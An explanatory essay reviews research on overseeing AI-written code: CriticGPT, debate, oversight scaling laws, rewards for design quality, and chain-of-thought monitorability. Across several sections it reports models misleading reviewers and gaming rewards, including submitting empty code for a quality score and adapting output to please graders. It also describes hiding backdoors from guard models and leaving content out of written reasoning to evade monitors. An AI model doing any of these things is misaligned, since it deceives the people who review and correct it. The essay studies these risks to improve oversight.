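In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to review code. Contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described each one. They then rated critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would score well.

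CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring ChatGPT mistakes, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT reported more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than people did. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, with fewer false reports.

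CriticGPT also critiqued training answers that a person had rated "flawless", most of which didn't involve code. When it reported a problem, a second person agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, a second person gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison somewhat exaggerates how much reading a critique helps, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

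McAleese and colleagues list limits that matter a lot for design. Most of the code samples were short, the critic couldn't explore a project with several files, and the experiment didn't cover bugs spread over many lines. The training method would also be hard to extend to design because it relies on contractors inserting bugs. Critics trained without the inserted bugs did much worse, probably because raters agreed less when they had no known bug to look for. A contractor can reverse a comparison in a minute, but would have to alter a whole system to insert a believable case of hidden coupling.

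Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied the opposite problem, an AI system that learns to get wrong answers past its reviewers. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for outputs that people rate highly. The researchers had too few human ratings of code, so they instead rewarded a small coding model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for a problem. They chose this substitute because reviewers in a pilot had mostly judged programs by running two or three simple tests.

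Ten computing students then judged programs from before and after this training. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Students' verdict was wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Students accepted a wrong program | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The students approved 14.3 percentage points more programs after the training, though the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. The students spent slightly longer on each one, so they weren't being careless. When the researchers instead rewarded the model for passing every test, it wrote more correct programs and its wrong programs misled people far less often. This suggests the weak reward caused the problem.

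The training also gave the model's wrong programs fewer helper functions and more complex logic, which made them harder to read. The students had to rely more on their own simple tests, which the model had learned to pass. The programs were short contest solutions and only ten people took part, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often an experienced reviewer would accept a badly designed system.

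### Newer experiments on debate and human oversight

Elasky and colleagues tested debate with models from 2025 and 2026. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was right. Judges were more accurate with debate than when they heard only from the proposer in three of five model pairings, but only one of the three involved code. In that pairing, accuracy rose by 14.0 points, or 7.3 with a simpler prompt, on a scale that weights recognising right and wrong answers equally.

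Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. In one pairing where debate didn't help, the researchers examined a set of correct verdicts and found that the judge had checked the solution itself in 67% to 82% of them without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. This resembles automation bias in people.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so one independent critique would be more efficient for this kind of task. Elasky and colleagues hope the method will also help with questions that have no automatic test, but they didn't try it on any.

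Critics might help more with design than with contest problems. Elasky and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which debate helped judges most when they couldn't see the text that a question was about, because the debaters quoted the relevant parts. Someone reading a diff is in a similar position, since some of the evidence may be in files they haven't opened. A critic that points to the tax job gives them evidence they lacked. But this is an inference from reading-comprehension questions, and nobody seems to have tested it on software design.

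Debate may also work better for people than for weaker AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries improved people's judgements, but results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%. The fall could be due to chance (p = .068).

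For people who supervise coding agents directly, the evidence is less encouraging. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examined 71 cases in which a participant worked on a task with a silent defect. In a task about refunds, rerunning the provided example or asking the agent to check its code wasn't necessarily enough. Participants had to notice that the refund logic didn't match what the task required. Some participants saw evidence of a defect and still didn't get it fixed. Participants did better in the second round, so people may be able to learn this skill. The refund defect was visible in the code, and a reviewer of a large design would often have less evidence.

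### How oversight changes as AI improves

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well weaker models can oversee stronger ones. They treated oversight as a game between a guard and an opponent that tries to get past it, and gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role. Elo ratings come from chess, and the guard's chance of winning is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − guard's rating) ÷ 400))

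If the opponent's rating is 400 points higher, the guard wins about 9% of the time. The researchers then related these ratings to each model's general ability. Greater ability mostly helps the guard in some games and the opponent in others.

Oversight can also be attempted in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Adding stages makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed. If each of three steps works 80% of the time, the whole chain works about 51% of the time (0.8³).

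At a gap of 400 points in general ability, oversight had an estimated 51.7% chance of success in debate but only 10.0% in a game where the opponent hides a backdoor (secret harmful behaviour) in a program. These figures are projections from fitted curves. In the actual backdoor games, even the strongest opponents won little more than 50% of the time against the weakest guards.

The 10.0% isn't a detection rate for design flaws either. The opponents inserted the backdoors on purpose, whereas most design flaws are presumably accidental. Stronger models did better mainly because more of their sabotaged programs worked, not because they hid the backdoors better. The game also used single programs, and Engels and colleagues note that real attacks can span several files. The finding that success depends a lot on the task probably does apply to design, so good results in debate don't show that people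 or weaker models can oversee a complicated codebase.

### Rewarding code that looks well designed

A company that trains a coding agent usually wants to score each piece of work soon after the agent finishes it. A design flaw might not cause trouble for nine months, so the score has to depend on things visible now, such as clear names, short functions or tidy folders. These are often signs of good design, but an agent could learn to produce them without designing well. Such training might encourage the "modular mirage" of tidy but incoherent files that Zhu and colleagues described, though their study doesn't show that training caused it.

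Tests alone don't reward good design. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) points out that a pass-or-fail reward is the same for a repair of the underlying cause as for a superficial workaround that passes the same tests. Researchers have therefore proposed rewards for structure. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes some that are given for dividing code into well-defined functions, and others based on people's judgements of readability.

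*Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025) shows how such a reward can work in practice:

reward = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × correctness + 0.5 × quality

Each part of the reward runs from 0 to 1. Correctness is the share of tests the program passes, and quality comes from an automatic analysis tool. Suppose one program passes every test and gets 0.4 for quality, while another passes half the tests and gets 0.9. If both have the right format, the first scores 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.70 and the second scores 0.2 + 0.15 + 0.45 = 0.80, so the program that fails half its tests gets the higher reward. Different weights could reverse that order, but no choice of weights would make the quality score reflect a flaw that the tool can't detect.

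Kadam describes a training study in which a quality score failed in an extreme way. A model rewarded only for quality learned to submit empty code or comments, which scored very well. A developer would notice this immediately, but would find it much harder to notice a hidden dependency between neat modules in working code.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests whether models adapt their style to please a grader. The researchers led models to believe that the grader preferred a harmless feature of Python code, such as double quotation marks instead of single ones, then checked whether the models' code changed to match. A model that changes its quotation marks for a grader might also change how it arranges files, but the researchers didn't test that.

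Experiments have shown that a weak reward can make wrong programs harder for people to judge, and that a model can exploit an automatic quality score. We can only infer that rewarding apparent design quality would produce systems with hidden design flaws. Kadam found no well-documented study that trained a model on a learned reward for maintainability and then measured the result independently, so we don't know whether such training would improve maintainability or only its appearance.

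One way to avoid judging a design by its appearance is to have agents build on it immediately. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) introduces CodeThread, which compares how well an agent can build on another agent's code and on code written by people. Its results suggest that agents' code makes later work harder, that this difficulty grows as others reuse or extend the code, and that measures of complexity and verbosity don't fully capture it. A training reward could use the same approach, measuring how well several future features work on top of a design. This would give feedback in hours instead of months, but only on the kinds of future change that somebody thought to include. An agent might also easily extend code that would confuse a person.

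### Why an agent's explanation may not be enough

Reviewers can ask an agent why it chose a design, as they often ask a colleague. Many models also write out their reasoning as they work, which might show whether an agent considered the tax job. But a model that can make a difficult decision without writing down its reasoning may leave no such evidence, and the explanation it gives afterwards may not be the real reason.

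The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) says that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words.

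OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. One cause is that models better at predicting text can also solve more problems without writing out the steps.

The 40-minute figure comes from maths problems, so it doesn't translate directly to software design. A decision about a large system may need much more reasoning, and more of that reasoning would then probably appear in writing. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for behaviour that requires long reasoning or is hard to hide. But if an agent can do 40 minutes' worth of maths without visible steps, it can presumably also decide where to put a function or which table to reuse without showing its reasoning.

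Reviewers can still use an agent's explanation if they treat it as a set of claims to check. They can verify a statement such as "No other module reads this column" regardless of why the agent wrote it. A stated reason such as "I chose this because it is simpler to maintain" is harder to check and should count for much less.

### Reversible errors and cheaper repairs

The case for worrying less about design flaws is fairly strong, because software is easier to change than most things people build. A team can undo a merge, or replace a design that looks bad after six months. AI also makes replacement faster. Sumner's port of Bun, for example, covered more than half a million lines in 11 days. If an agent can restructure a module overnight, it may be sensible to accept an imperfect design and fix it when it causes trouble.

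AI may also make structure easier to inspect. An agent can list every place that reads a column, draw the dependencies between modules, or check each night for copies of the same rule. People could do these things before, but rarely had the time. In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, critics improved along with the models they reviewed, and AI critics of structure could improve in the same way.

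This is a good reason not to hold up every change for a long design review. But a team can repair only the flaws it notices, and it needs a way to check whether the repair broke anything. Bun had a million test assertions to check the new version against. The shop has no test that compares the tax total with the full price of each order, so an agent that reorganised the checkout code could keep the flaw or add another.

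Some effects also remain after a team fixes the code. If the agent's order page let one shop see another's customers, correcting the query won't make that information private again. If the gift-card change overwrote amount_due without recording the value of each card, the shop may have to reconstruct the original prices from other records before it can correct its tax returns. Decisions about a public interface are hard to undo because other companies may have built software on it.

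*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes that agents suggest changes and accountable people approve or reject any that alter a recorded decision or an agreement between parts of a system. It argues that human effort should go to decisions because they are much rarer than changes. Someone still has to recognise when an ordinary feature contains a decision, and Monperrus's plan has the same difficulty.

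Teams can give the most attention to design decisions that are hard to reverse. To find them, they can ask what would still be wrong after they fixed the code. If they merge the copies of the tax rule before the law changes, nothing would be. With the order page, the wrong people may already have seen orders, and fixing the code can't undo that, so a person should check how the system separates the shops before the second one signs up.
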